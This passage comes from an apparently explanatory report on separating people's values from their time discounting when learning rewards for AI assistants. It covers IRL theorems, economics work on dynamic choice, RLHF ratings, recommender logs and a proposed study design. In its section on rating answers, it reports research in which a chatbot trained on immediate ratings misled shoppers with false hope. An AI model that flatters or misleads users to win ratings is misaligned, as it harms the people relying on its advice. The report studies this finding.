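Naive people may also buy products that researchers intend as commitments. Mahajan and colleagues offered households a choice between a net alone, with the option of paying for re-treatment later, and a net bundled with two re-treatments. They designed the bundle for sophisticated households, but naive ones were more likely to buy it. The gym example suggests a possible reason. A membership makes exercise possible without forcing it, so the naive agent buys one, while the sophisticated agent doesn't because he expects not to use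 it. Signing a contract that imposed a fine for not exercising would be better evidence of sophistication.

People may sign commitment contracts to please the researcher, or because they misjudge how often they will fail. Mahajan and colleagues mention a field experiment by Bai and coauthors in which few of the people who chose commitment contracts kept to them. Bai and coauthors attribute this to partial naivety. The most informative design would therefore record what people plan, what they would pay to bind themselves, and what they eventually do. Paying for a binding commitment is good evidence that someone expects a conflict with their later self, but people who refuse one may still have that conflict.

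### Inferring the preferences of people who avoid temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman brought these ideas into machine learning in 2015. Their program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely many combinations of preferences, discounting, foresight and beliefs are, given what a person does. In their main example, an agent walks through a neighborhood with a donut store and a vegetarian cafe. A naive agent sets out for the cafe along a route that passes the donut store and gives in to the temptation to stop there, while a sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the store.

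For example, suppose the donut has a reward of 6 and the cafe a reward of 10, with the same weights as in the gym example. The short route passes the donut store after three steps and reaches the cafe after four. The long route avoids the store and reaches the cafe after five steps.

| | Donut | Cafe by the short route | Cafe by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/5 = 2.00 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
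| Outside the donut store | 6 | 10/2 = 5 | – |

The naive agent chooses the short route because it expects to get 2.00, but then eats the donut. The sophisticated agent knows that the short route ends with a donut, worth 1.50, so it chooses the long route, which is worth 1.67.

The detour is informative because an exponential discounter who wanted to reach the cafe would take the short route. The agent takes an extra step as a form of commitment. The naive agent's walk is much less informative, because someone who simply prefers donuts would take the same route and stop at the same place. Telling these two apart requires observations from other occasions, such as when the cafe comes first or both places are far away. This helps explain why the inferred probability that the agent prefers the cafe was only 0.59 in the donut example at the start of this report.

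An agent may also take a detour because it enjoys the longer walk or wrongly believes that the short route is closed. Evans and colleagues allow for false beliefs, which makes their program less likely to attribute a detour to self-control when the agent was misinformed. But when several explanations fit equally well, the program's conclusion depends on how likely the analyst considered each one beforehand. Skalse and Abate point out that this early work did not formally establish which rewards its algorithms could recover.

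## Using the learned reward under a different discount rate

Even if an analyst knows a person's discount function exactly, an assistant meant to correct for the person's impatience must also predict what they would choose if they were more patient. The discount function and the observed choices are not enough to determine this. For example, we could not tell from Erin's δ whether she should take the course.

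### What remains when the discount factor changes

Potential shaping adds δΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward in every period, which leaves the behavior of someone with discount factor δ unchanged. If an assistant evaluates the same plan with another factor, δ′, the additions along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are worth

[δΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + δ′ × [δΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + δ′² × [δΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

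Each later state appears twice. For instance, s₁ contributes δΦ(s₁) when the person arrives and −δ′Φ(s₁) when they leave. Collecting these terms gives

−Φ(s₀) + (δ − δ′) × [Φ(s₁) + δ′Φ(s₂) + δ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect choices. The rest disappears only if δ′ equals δ. Otherwise, two reward functions that explain the person's behavior equally well can rank plans differently.

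The difference depends on how long the consequences last. Let Φ be 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and let the monthly discount factor rise from 0.9 to 0.99. The shaping term then lowers a plan's value by 0.09 if the plan puts the person in that state for one month, by 1.02 if for a year, and by 9 if permanently.

In the monthly exercise problem, many reward functions fit someone who has a δ of 0.9 and exercises in 45 percent of unfit months and 60 percent of fit months. They differ in how much better a month without exercise is when the person is fit than when they are unfit. The table shows how often a more patient version of the person would exercise under each reward function.

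| Extra reward of a fit month | Exercises when unfit, δ = 0.9 | Exercises when unfit, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −40.3 | 45% | 11% |
| −4.3 | 45% | 40% |
| −0.3 | 45% | 45% |
| 3.7 | 45% | 50% |
| 39.7 | 45% | 85% |

The fourth row corresponds to a value function that is 4 higher when the person is fit. Exercising raises the chance of being fit next month by 0.5, so the formula predicts a change of 0.5 × 0.09 × 4 = 0.18 in the log odds. The actual change is slightly larger, at 0.19, because a fit person exercises more often and so tends to stay fit.

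### Theorems for any discount function

Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises with hyperbolic and other discount functions. They assume that the analyst observes exact choice probabilities in one environment and knows its transition probabilities. The analyst also knows the person's discount function, how random their choices are, and whether they are resolute, naive or sophisticated, but knows nothing about the rewards in advance. Every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future.

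Their Theorem 8 applies whenever the person's discount function and the assistant's differ at some delay that an episode can reach. In that case, there is an environment in which, for every reward function, another one produces the same behavior under the person's discount function but different behavior under the assistant's.

The proof uses a choice between stopping immediately and following a fixed path. Suppose the person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Adding 1 to the reward for stopping and 4 to the reward three steps along the path doesn't change the person's behavior, because the later addition has a weight of 1/4 and both options gain 1. An assistant with δ = 0.9 values the later addition at 4 × 0.729 = 2.92, so the path gains 1.92 relative to stopping. Larger or negative additions can make the assistant prefer either option.

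Theorem 8 guarantees only that such an environment exists, and it might be an unusual one. Theorem 9 covers nearly every environment with episodes that end. It requires only that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some state before the episode ends, and that the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step.

Theorem 9 applies to removing present bias. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957, Dan gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.67. For him, a bonus of 1 for entering a state therefore cancels a penalty of 1.49 for leaving it one step later. Without present bias, the penalty counts as 1.43, so entering the state has a net value of −0.43. Even an analyst who knows Dan's β and δ exactly can't tell what he would choose without present bias. The earlier calculation for Dan avoided this problem by assuming that exercising has a reward of −2 and being unfit has a reward of 0.

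Better information about discounting would not help, because the theorems already assume that the analyst knows the discount function. Information about rewards can help:

- If the analyst knows the true reward of one action in every state, no shaping term can change the other rewards without also changing this one.
- If the analyst knows that rewards depend only on the state, most shaping terms are impossible, because they would make the reward depend on the action.
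- If the analyst observes the same person in a second environment, many of the rivals may no longer fit, as happened with the better exercise program.

The ambiguity is harmless if the assistant keeps the person's own discount factor and the environment stays the same. Every reward function that fits the behavior then ranks all plans in the same order as the true reward function, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for exponential discounters who follow the softmax rule.

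### Predictions that don't depend on the reference action

Economists have studied the same problem by asking which predictions depend on the reward they assign to the reference action. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, start from a formula for the rewards of any other action a:

rewards of a = A × (rewards of the reference action) + b

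Here A is a matrix that depends only on δ and the transition probabilities, while b also depends on the choice probabilities. The rewards of the reference action are therefore the only unknowns. A prediction is identified if it is the same for all possible values of those rewards.

In 2014, Norets and Tang, and separately Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, showed that analysts can predict how behavior responds to adding a known amount to a reward, but generally not how it responds to a change in transition probabilities. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki also found that fixing the reference reward biases predictions about a changed discount factor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that analysts can predict behavior after an option disappears, but generally not after a reward changes by a percentage or one group is given the rewards of another.

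Three of the reward functions for the exercise problem illustrate the difference. The table shows how often the person would exercise when unfit if δ stayed at 0.9.

| Change | Fit month worth 3.7 more | Fit month worth 0.3 less | Fit month worth 4.3 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Add 0.5 to the reward for exercising | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Halve the reward for exercising when unfit | 76% | 53% | 26% |
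| Raise the chance of being fit after exercising from 0.8 to 0.9 | 55% | 45% | 36% |

The effect of halving the reward depends on its original value, whereas the effect of adding 0.5 does not. In the first column, exercising when unfit has a reward of −3.68, so halving it makes exercise more attractive by 1.84. In the last column, the reward is +2.08, so halving it makes exercise less attractive by 1.04.

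Kalouptsidi and colleagues find a similar reversal in a model of how US farmers use their land. An earlier study by Scott assumed that some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead use farmland resale prices to measure the value of being in each state of the model, and they reject Scott's assumption based on these prices. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predict opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting crops, which resembles a tax on fertilizer.

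When people compete, analysts may be unable to predict the effect of adding even a known amount to a reward unless they know the reference rewards. *Dynamic Games* explains that changing one firm's payoff alters its behavior, which changes its rivals' best responses.

Welfare is harder to identify than behavior. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) shows that welfare levels and percentage changes in welfare generally depend on conventions that don't affect predicted choices. In the exercise problem, if the reward for skipping is set to 0, the total value of being unfit is 6.84. A bonus of 0.5 for exercising raises this value by 2.97, or 43 percent. Adding 1 to every reward changes no choices but raises the value before the bonus to 16.84, so the same gain is 18 percent.

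### Guessing the discount factor wrongly

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the person's discount factor, δ, but in practice analysts often guess it. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in δ removes any useful guarantee about the learned reward function.

Their result uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Computing it takes three steps:

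1. For each reward function, consider every version that differs from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Pick the smallest version, measured by the square root of the sum of squared rewards.
2. Divide that version by its size, so that multiplying all rewards by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

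The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all plans in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance limits how much a person could lose if an assistant used one reward function in place of the other. A distance of 0.5 is a large error. By Skalse and Abate's formula, it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while perpendicular reward functions are 0.71 apart. Skalse and Abate nonetheless describe 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, meaning that the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

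Theorem 4 of that paper shows that if the assumed δ differs at all from the true one, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, whatever discount factor is used to compute the distance.

The proof relies on reward functions that consist only of a shaping term. At the matching discount factor, someone with such a reward function or its opposite is indifferent between all plans, so under the softmax rule they choose every option equally often. At another discount factor, the two reward functions can rank plans in opposite orders, and any single estimate must then be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

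This is a worst case, since few people choose every option equally often, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of reward functions is enough to break their guarantee. Their longer paper proves a broader result: whatever a person does, some of the reward functions that fit their behavior will rank plans in nearly opposite orders when the discount factor changes. But the differences between those reward functions may have to be very large. In the exercise problem, if the assistant uses δ = 0.91 instead of 0.9, a fit month would have to be worth about 37 more than an unfit one before exercising when unfit looked better than skipping. For comparison, adding 0.5 to the reward for exercising raises its frequency from 45 to 58 percent.

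If the analyst can fix the level of rewards, a small error in δ usually causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Suppose the analyst knows that, when the person skips exercise, a fit month is worth 3.7 more than an unfit one. With the correct δ of 0.9, the analyst would conclude that exercising is 2.00 less pleasant than skipping. With δ = 0.91, the estimate would be 2.02. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and coauthors (2021) in which wrong behavioral models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

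Lasting consequences are an exception. Suppose choices show that a person values a permanent monthly benefit, starting next month, at 10 in total. The benefit is then worth 0.10 a month if the monthly δ is 0.99, and 0.20 a month if it is 0.98. An error of 0.01 in δ can therefore double the inferred reward, even for an ordinary person.

Misjudging the randomness of a person's choices is less serious because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change the ranking of plans.

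Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid their negative results, provided the set still includes the true one. They also propose a version of their analysis for cases where the analyst knows which reward functions are likely. That version would be more useful for judging a particular application than a guarantee that has to hold for every conceivable person.

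### Checks before changing the discount rate

Analysts often test a model on choices they left out when fitting it. If those choices come from the same setting as the fitted ones, the test can't distinguish between reward functions that fit equally well. A better test uses a setting where actions have different consequences, or the same consequences at different times, but the rewards don't change.

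Analysts should first check that the rival explanations predict different behavior in the new setting. Under the better exercise program, the three reward functions in the last table predict exercise in 55, 45 and 36 percent of unfit months, so the program is a good test. With 400 recorded decisions, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The program would not distinguish Ann from Ben, but moving the health benefit into the same month as the exercise would.

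Passing such a test doesn't directly confirm what a more patient version of the person would do, because the person still uses their own discount factor in the new setting. It helps only by narrowing the set of possible rewards.

If several reward functions remain, the analyst can report the conclusion for all of them. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows that when the outcome of interest is a single number, its possible values form an interval, and explains how to calculate the endpoints. Suppose an analyst of the exercise problem assumes only that a fit month is worth between 0 and 8 more than an unfit one. At δ = 0.99, the person would then exercise in somewhere between 45 and 55 percent of unfit months. The analyst can conclude that greater patience would not make this person exercise less, but cannot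 tell whether they would exercise in more than half of unfit months.

Outside measurements can narrow the interval. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that observed rewards for a reference action, or for a known mix of actions, can replace the usual assumption of zero. For firms, these measurements sometimes come from markets. Kalouptsidi's 2014 study of shipping used the prices of new and scrapped ships and found that scrap values varied greatly with market conditions, so no fixed value would have been right.

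For individuals, an analyst could offer a payment for exercising and ask how much the person would pay to be fit. Suppose a bonus of $10 for each month of exercise raises the share of unfit months in which the person exercises from 45 to 58 percent. As the table shows, the analyst can infer that $10 is worth 0.5 without knowing the other rewards. If the person would pay $74 to be fit for one month, a fit month is worth about 3.7 more than an unfit one, as long as each dollar matters equally to them. The question has to make clear that the month of fitness would have no effect on later months. If the person included later benefits in their answer, the analyst would overestimate the reward of being fit, and therefore how much a more patient version of the person would exercise.

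## What the data used to train AI systems reveal about discounting

Developers mostly train AI systems on comparisons between clips of a robot's behavior, ratings of chatbot answers, logs from recommendation systems, and corrections. These data are cheaper to collect than answers to questions such as what people would pay to be fit for a month, which developers rarely ask. To separate discounting from values, the data would have to reflect the time preference of the person the system is meant to serve and include situations where the immediate reward is the same but the future differs.

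| Data | Whose time preference could matter | What varies only the future | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips | The rater's, or the one the rater thinks appropriate | Clips with equal rewards but different final states | Treating expected later success as an immediate reward |
| Ratings of chat answers | The same | Usually nothing | Treating a false forecast as a preference |
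| Recommender logs | The user's | Usually nothing | Treating impulse as value |
| Corrections | The supervisor's | Usually nothing | Treating a slow reaction as approval |
| Choices by people still learning what they like | The learner's | The time left to use what they learn | Treating an experiment as a preference |

### The discount factor in the training code

Most software for learning rewards contains a discount factor, but a programmer usually chose it, and it is not an estimate of anyone's time preference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that current training algorithms often need a discount factor below the true one for the task. They are skeptical of assuming a discount factor below 1 when inferring rewards, because people don't usually discount exponentially. They also wrote that the field lacked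 "a rigorous treatment of discounting".

Three papers from 2026 do not estimate δ. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 1. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes it as given. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) leaves it out. Some of the algorithms described earlier estimate δ together with the rewards, but their tests used simulated agents and monkeys.

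### Comparing clips of behavior

In one common method, raters watch two short clips and say which they prefer. The learner usually assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip, a total called the partial return, and apply the softmax rule to the two totals. Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. If outcomes are certain and δ is 1,

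regret = value of the first state − (rewards in the clip + value of the last state)

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Raters who use partial return would choose each clip half the time, while raters who use regret would choose the first 98 percent of the time.

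The two models agree if outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes. Raters then have no future beyond the clips to consider.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and each move uses gas. After excluding people who seemed to misunderstand the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 raters. The regret model gave a typical probability of 57 percent to the rater's choice, compared with 54 percent for partial return and 50 percent for guessing. This improvement is small. More convincing evidence for the regret model is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved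 more.

This test varies the future while holding the present fixed, which the researchers could do because they set the rewards themselves. In principle, they could also have used it to estimate δ, since the last state of a three-step clip would have a weight of δ³. But the estimate would be weak evidence of the raters' own impatience, because the researchers paid them $5 whatever happened to the van and told them to maximize its profit. A rater who gave the last state too little weight may not have noticed that the van was heading for a sheep.

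Time preference is also too weak to matter within a clip. At a discount rate of 33 percent a year, the corrected average from experiments, the weight on a reward falls by about one part in 100 million for each second of delay. If raters care less about a mistake at the end of a short clip than about one at the start, the reason must be something else, such as attention.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best behavior even if δ is unknown. This result is weaker than separating δ from the rewards. If each clip shows a single action, regret depends only on how much worse that action is than the best one. Exercising is 0.20 worse than skipping for both Ann and Ben, so these comparisons could not distinguish them. As with choice data, for any δ, some reward function produces the same regrets.

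*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where raters judge regret but the learner assumes they judge partial return. The learner then mistakes the shortfall, which already includes the discounted future, for the reward. In Ben's case, the learner would conclude that exercising has an immediate reward of −0.20 instead of −2 and that being fit has no value. An assistant that then tried to remove Ben's discounting would still compute −0.20 for exercising and advise him to skip it, although the correct figure is 2.00. The mistake is hard to notice because the learned reward leads to the right behavior unless someone changes the discounting.

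Asking raters for their reasons could help. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a person prefers that a robot pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one, but the choice alone doesn't show whether size or color matters. In their simulated tasks, adding a short reason made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as rewards learned by other methods when such accidental associations between features changed. But reasons can be ambiguous about time. One of their example reasons is that a robot "completes the task faster", which a rater might say because watching a slow robot is annoying or because they want the result sooner.

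### Rating answers for someone else

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Raters usually compare whole answers, and the learner treats each answer as a clip with one step. Knox and colleagues point out that δ then has no effect on the partial return, because the only reward is immediate. So under the usual model, developers can't infer δ from these comparisons, however many they collect.

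Raters may still think about later consequences, but often on behalf of someone else. Suppose Ben compares two answers to a question from Ann, one recommending that she exercise this month and the other that she skip it. Ben values being fit at 8 but knows that Ann values it at 4. How often he prefers the first answer depends on how much weight he gives to her future.

| How Ben judges the answers | Value of exercising minus skipping | Prefers the answer recommending exercise |
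|---|---|---|
| Ann's values and her δ of 0.9 | −0.20 | 45% |
| Ann's values and his own δ of 0.45 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Ann's values without discounting | 0.00 | 50% |

Ben has applied his own impatience to Ann's life, but a learner given only the 25 percent might infer that Ann dislikes exercise or cares little about her health. Instructions to raters could specify which of these judgments to make, but the developer would still have to check that the raters followed them.

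A rater's own impatience is more likely to affect how carefully they work. Reading a long answer takes effort now, while any harm from a careless rating falls on someone else later. Raters in a hurry might prefer answers that look good at a glance, and the learned reward could then reflect that preference instead of what users want.

### Rating answers before and after the outcome

People also rate answers to their own questions, often before they know whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on these ratings encourages a chatbot to give users false hope. They trained one version of a small language model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, given after simulating what the user would do and what would happen as a result. During training, a larger language model played the user and simulated the outcomes.

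They then tested the two versions on 200 people in an imaginary online store. Each person received a product requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked the chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy one and immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers scored the outcome as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

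| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would see no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 was probably caused by what the first chatbot told people. It might look like present bias, since people seem to like something at first and regret it later, but Liang and colleagues assigned people to the chatbots at random. The two groups should therefore have been about equally impatient, yet only one group's ratings fell. Like Cara, the people in that group had mistaken beliefs about the consequences of their choice, so they needed accurate information rather than help with self-control.

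The experiment could not have measured discounting, because people learned the outcome in the same session and were shopping to meet a requirement that someone else had set. Nobody had to wait for a benefit or use the product afterward.

With longer delays, switching to hindsight ratings would change how much weight the future gets. When Ben decides whether to exercise, exercising is worth −2 + 0.45 × 4 = −0.20 to him compared with skipping. Once the benefit has arrived, he no longer discounts it, so in hindsight exercising is worth −2 + 4 = 2.00 on average. A developer who trained an assistant on his hindsight ratings would remove his discounting without having decided to. The ratings could even overcorrect, since Ben would rate exercising at 4.00 if he gave no weight to unpleasantness that was already over.

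Ratings from both dates could in principle separate values from discounting. Ann's ratings would be −0.20 on the earlier date and 0.00 on the later one, while Ben's would be −0.20 and 2.00. If the analyst knows that exercising has an immediate reward of −2, the later benefit is 2.00 for Ann and 4.00 for Ben. Both valued that benefit at 1.80 on the earlier date, and dividing 1.80 by each person's later benefit gives the correct δ of 0.9 for Ann and 0.45 for Ben. The method requires people to forecast accurately, to use the rating scale in the same way on both dates and to give past unpleasantness its full weight. The last requirement is doubtful because most people feel relieved when pain is over.

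### Clicks and time spent

Recommender logs record the choices of the people the system is meant to serve, so users' own time preferences can affect the data. But much of what users do may be impulsive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2024) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side continues automatically with probability p; otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side remains interested after each item with probability q, and the user gets value from items only while this interest lasts.

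Let v be the average value of an item during that time, and W the value of spending the same time on something else. If the user visits at all, the averages for a visit are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1 for two users, Hugo and Iris.

| | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying interested (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | 0 | 0.75 |
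| Items viewed per visit | 5 | 5 |
| Items wanted per visit | 5 | 2 |
| Net value of a visit | 10 | 1 |
| Stops visiting if W rises above | 3 | 1.2 |

A system that equated time spent with value would assign Hugo and Iris the same benefit. Fitting a discount factor to the length of their visits would not correct this, because the data include no cases where later outcomes differ while immediate ones stay the same. Iris's extra viewing also isn't ordinary discounting, because her impulsive side doesn't compare the next item with anything later. Like the naive agent in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's donut example, she ends up with something she would not have chosen in advance.

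The last row of the table suggests that the decision to visit is better evidence. The reflective side makes that decision, so a slightly better alternative would make Iris leave, while Hugo would stay until the alternative was worth three times as much. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend measuring both how many people visit and how long they stay. They also suggest asking users how much time they wanted to spend, and seeing who leaves when the feed reminds them to take a break. A reminder would have little effect on Hugo, who is usually still interested, but would give Iris's reflective side a chance to leave.

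These methods can show that some behavior is a poor guide to what a user values, but they don't estimate δ. They also depend on treating the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, which is the ethical choice discussed earlier with present bias.

### Return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of users' return visits to infer what they value. In its model, each visit temporarily raises the chance of another, and the part of this increase that comes from impulse fades faster than the part that comes from real value. (The paper calls the rates of fading β, which is unrelated to the β used for present bias.) In the main simulations the rates are 4 and 1, so after one unit of time about 2 percent of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37 percent of the effect of real value. A visit a few minutes after the last one is therefore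 weaker evidence of value than a visit much later.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data can separate the two effects if they fade at different rates. The proof also requires enough variety in what the user sees, and assumes that the content of a visit doesn't depend on when earlier visits happened. That assumption would often fail in practice, because recommendation systems use a person's history to choose what to show next.

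The tests use simulated data that fit the model. In one test, the method recovers the simulated user's values well from about a million visits, but the error becomes very large when the two effects fade at the same rate. No real user would provide that many visits, although a platform could pool data from people who seem similar.

A slow effect can also come from something other than value. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addiction, which could keep someone returning for years to a service they wish they had never joined. Conversely, someone who finds a job through a site has no reason to return to it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest that declines with extended use, so a long gap between visits may mean only that a user has had enough for now.

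Even if the model is right, return visits would filter out only short-lived impulses, not ordinary discounting, because returning is itself a choice with delayed consequences. Suppose Ann and Ben use a fitness app only in months when they exercise. Both would then open it in 45 percent of months, and a system that used returns to measure value would estimate that they value their health equally.

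### Corrections and demonstrations

When someone stops a robot and corrects it, both the timing and the correction provide information. Wang and Fitzgerald use 876 corrections from 120 people to learn how people value a robot's behavior. They assume that people prefer the corrected movement to the planned one, and that before an intervention, the value of what the robot is doing either falls steadily or rises to a peak and then falls. The corrections were most useful for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behavior before them was most useful for predicting when people would intervene.

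Timing is a poor measure of how much someone cares about an outcome. Suppose stopping a robot has a reward of −1 because of the effort, and prevents a spill with a reward of −4. Intervening is worthwhile once the chance of a spill exceeds 25 percent. Someone who minds the spill half as much would wait until the chance reached 50 percent. But someone who does assign the spill a reward of −4 might also wait, because they expect the robot to recover or are slow to notice the problem.

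All of this happens within seconds, so time preference plays no part. It could matter if the consequences came later. Suppose a robot stacks a shelf badly, and the shelf may collapse next month. Someone who doesn't fix it might not care about the shelf, or might care but discount the collapse. A researcher could tell these apart by showing people the same mistake with different dates for the collapse. Fixing the shelf would take the same effort each time, so if people believed the dates, any difference in how often they fixed it would reflect the delay.

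Demonstrations have a similar problem when people perform a task for someone else. An operator who steers a robot arm to load a stranger's dishwasher may rush to finish their shift. A learner could infer that the owner of the dishes cares more about speed than about keeping the plates intact. Records of people acting in their own lives, such as Ann's and Ben's gym visits, reflect their time preference, but they have all the problems of choice data.

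### People who are still learning what they like

The methods described so far assume that people know their own rewards. Someone new to a streaming service may not know which films they enjoy, so their early choices are partly experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can infer from these choices without seeing how much the person enjoys each film.

They consider two kinds of learner. In the long run, the first does almost as well on average as someone who knew the best choice from the start. An observer can work out this learner's best action but cannot reliably recover the size of the rewards. Knowing the best action isn't enough to separate values from discounting, because the methods described earlier depend on how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

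The second kind of learner follows the softmax rule, using estimates that approach the true values over time. If the observer also knows the total of those values, they can eventually infer each one from how often the learner makes each choice. But when actions have later consequences, these are Q values, so even a perfect estimate of them would not separate the learner's rewards from its time preference if δ is unknown.

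Experimenting also requires patience. Suppose Jo watches one film a week and usually chooses comedies. She thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a horror film would give her 1 more unit of reward than a comedy, and a 75 percent chance that it would give her 1 unit less. Trying one therefore has an expected reward 0.5 lower than watching a comedy. But if she likes it, she can watch horror films for the rest of her subscription.

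With four weeks left after tonight, the experiment is worthwhile if

0.25 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴) > 0.5

This is true if her weekly δ is above about 0.74. An observer who ignored learning would see her choose a horror film and conclude that she prefers horror films to comedies. Three times out of four she would go back to comedies the following week, which the observer might take for a change in taste or a failure of self-control.

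An observer who allowed for learning could measure Jo's discounting by looking at how her choices change as her subscription nears its end. The number of weeks left doesn't affect how much she would enjoy the film tonight, but with fewer weeks left, what she learns from it is less useful. With three weeks left, the experiment is worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.81. So if Jo would try a horror film with four weeks left but not with three, her δ is between 0.74 and 0.81. This calculation ignores random shifts in her mood, and it depends on knowing what she expects. If she actually thought her chance of liking the film was 30 percent, the same behavior would imply a δ between about 0.61 and 0.65.

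## A study design worked through with numbers

The data that developers already collect rarely include cases where a person's future changes but their present stays the same. An assistant could create such cases by offering users trades between work on different dates. The design below uses dull work, such as transcribing text, because users can't borrow or save it.

### The offers

Each user has b minutes of dull work due on a certain Friday. The assistant offers to cancel this work if the user does c minutes on the Friday before. One user might choose whether to do 20 minutes to avoid 30, and another whether to do 25 to avoid 35. The assistant picks b and c at random, independently of each other.

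It also assigns each user at random to one of two groups. The same-day group decides on the first Friday, just before the c minutes would begin, and the advance group decides a week earlier. Both groups trade work between the same two dates, so they differ only in when they decide.

A week's notice is probably enough. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) reports that Augenblick (2018) found present bias over similar work to fade within three days. An assistant could check this by asking some users on other days. The registered study plan *Short-term discounting in real-effort task* uses text messages to ask on different days, for example on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday about work on Friday.

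Suppose a minute of work has a reward of −k when the user does it. The same-day group gives the c minutes full weight and the b minutes, which are a week away, a weight of βδ. For the advance group, the c minutes are one week away and the b minutes two, so the weights are βδ and βδ². Under the softmax rule,

on the day: log odds of accepting = constant + βδk × b − k × c

in advance: log odds of accepting = constant + βδ²k × b − βδk × c

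The constants can differ between the groups. They absorb anything that doesn't depend on the number of minutes, such as the satisfaction of getting work out of the way.

The response to b is how much the log odds rise for each extra minute the user would avoid. The response to c is how much they fall for each extra minute the user would have to do first. Dividing the response to b by the response to c gives βδk/k = βδ on the day and βδ²k/βδk = δ in advance. The analyst doesn't need to know how much users dislike the work, because k cancels. If k is 0.1, the results might look like this:

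| | Response to b | Response to c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day group | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.63 |
| Advance group | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.90 |

So δ is 0.90 per week, and β is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. The advance group's ratio doesn't contain β, so this design can separate the two numbers, which is usually not possible with observational data.

The responses to c give a second estimate of βδ. Both groups are considering the same minutes on the same Friday, but the same-day group counts those minutes in full, while the advance group weights them by βδ. Dividing the advance group's response by the same-day group's gives 0.063/0.100 = 0.63, as before.

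Paying users for the work would be simpler than letting them trade it, but the analyst would then also have to model how they discount the payment. Cerrone (2026) finds that assuming people are equally aware of their present bias over money and over effort can distort the estimates.

### From the estimates to a value

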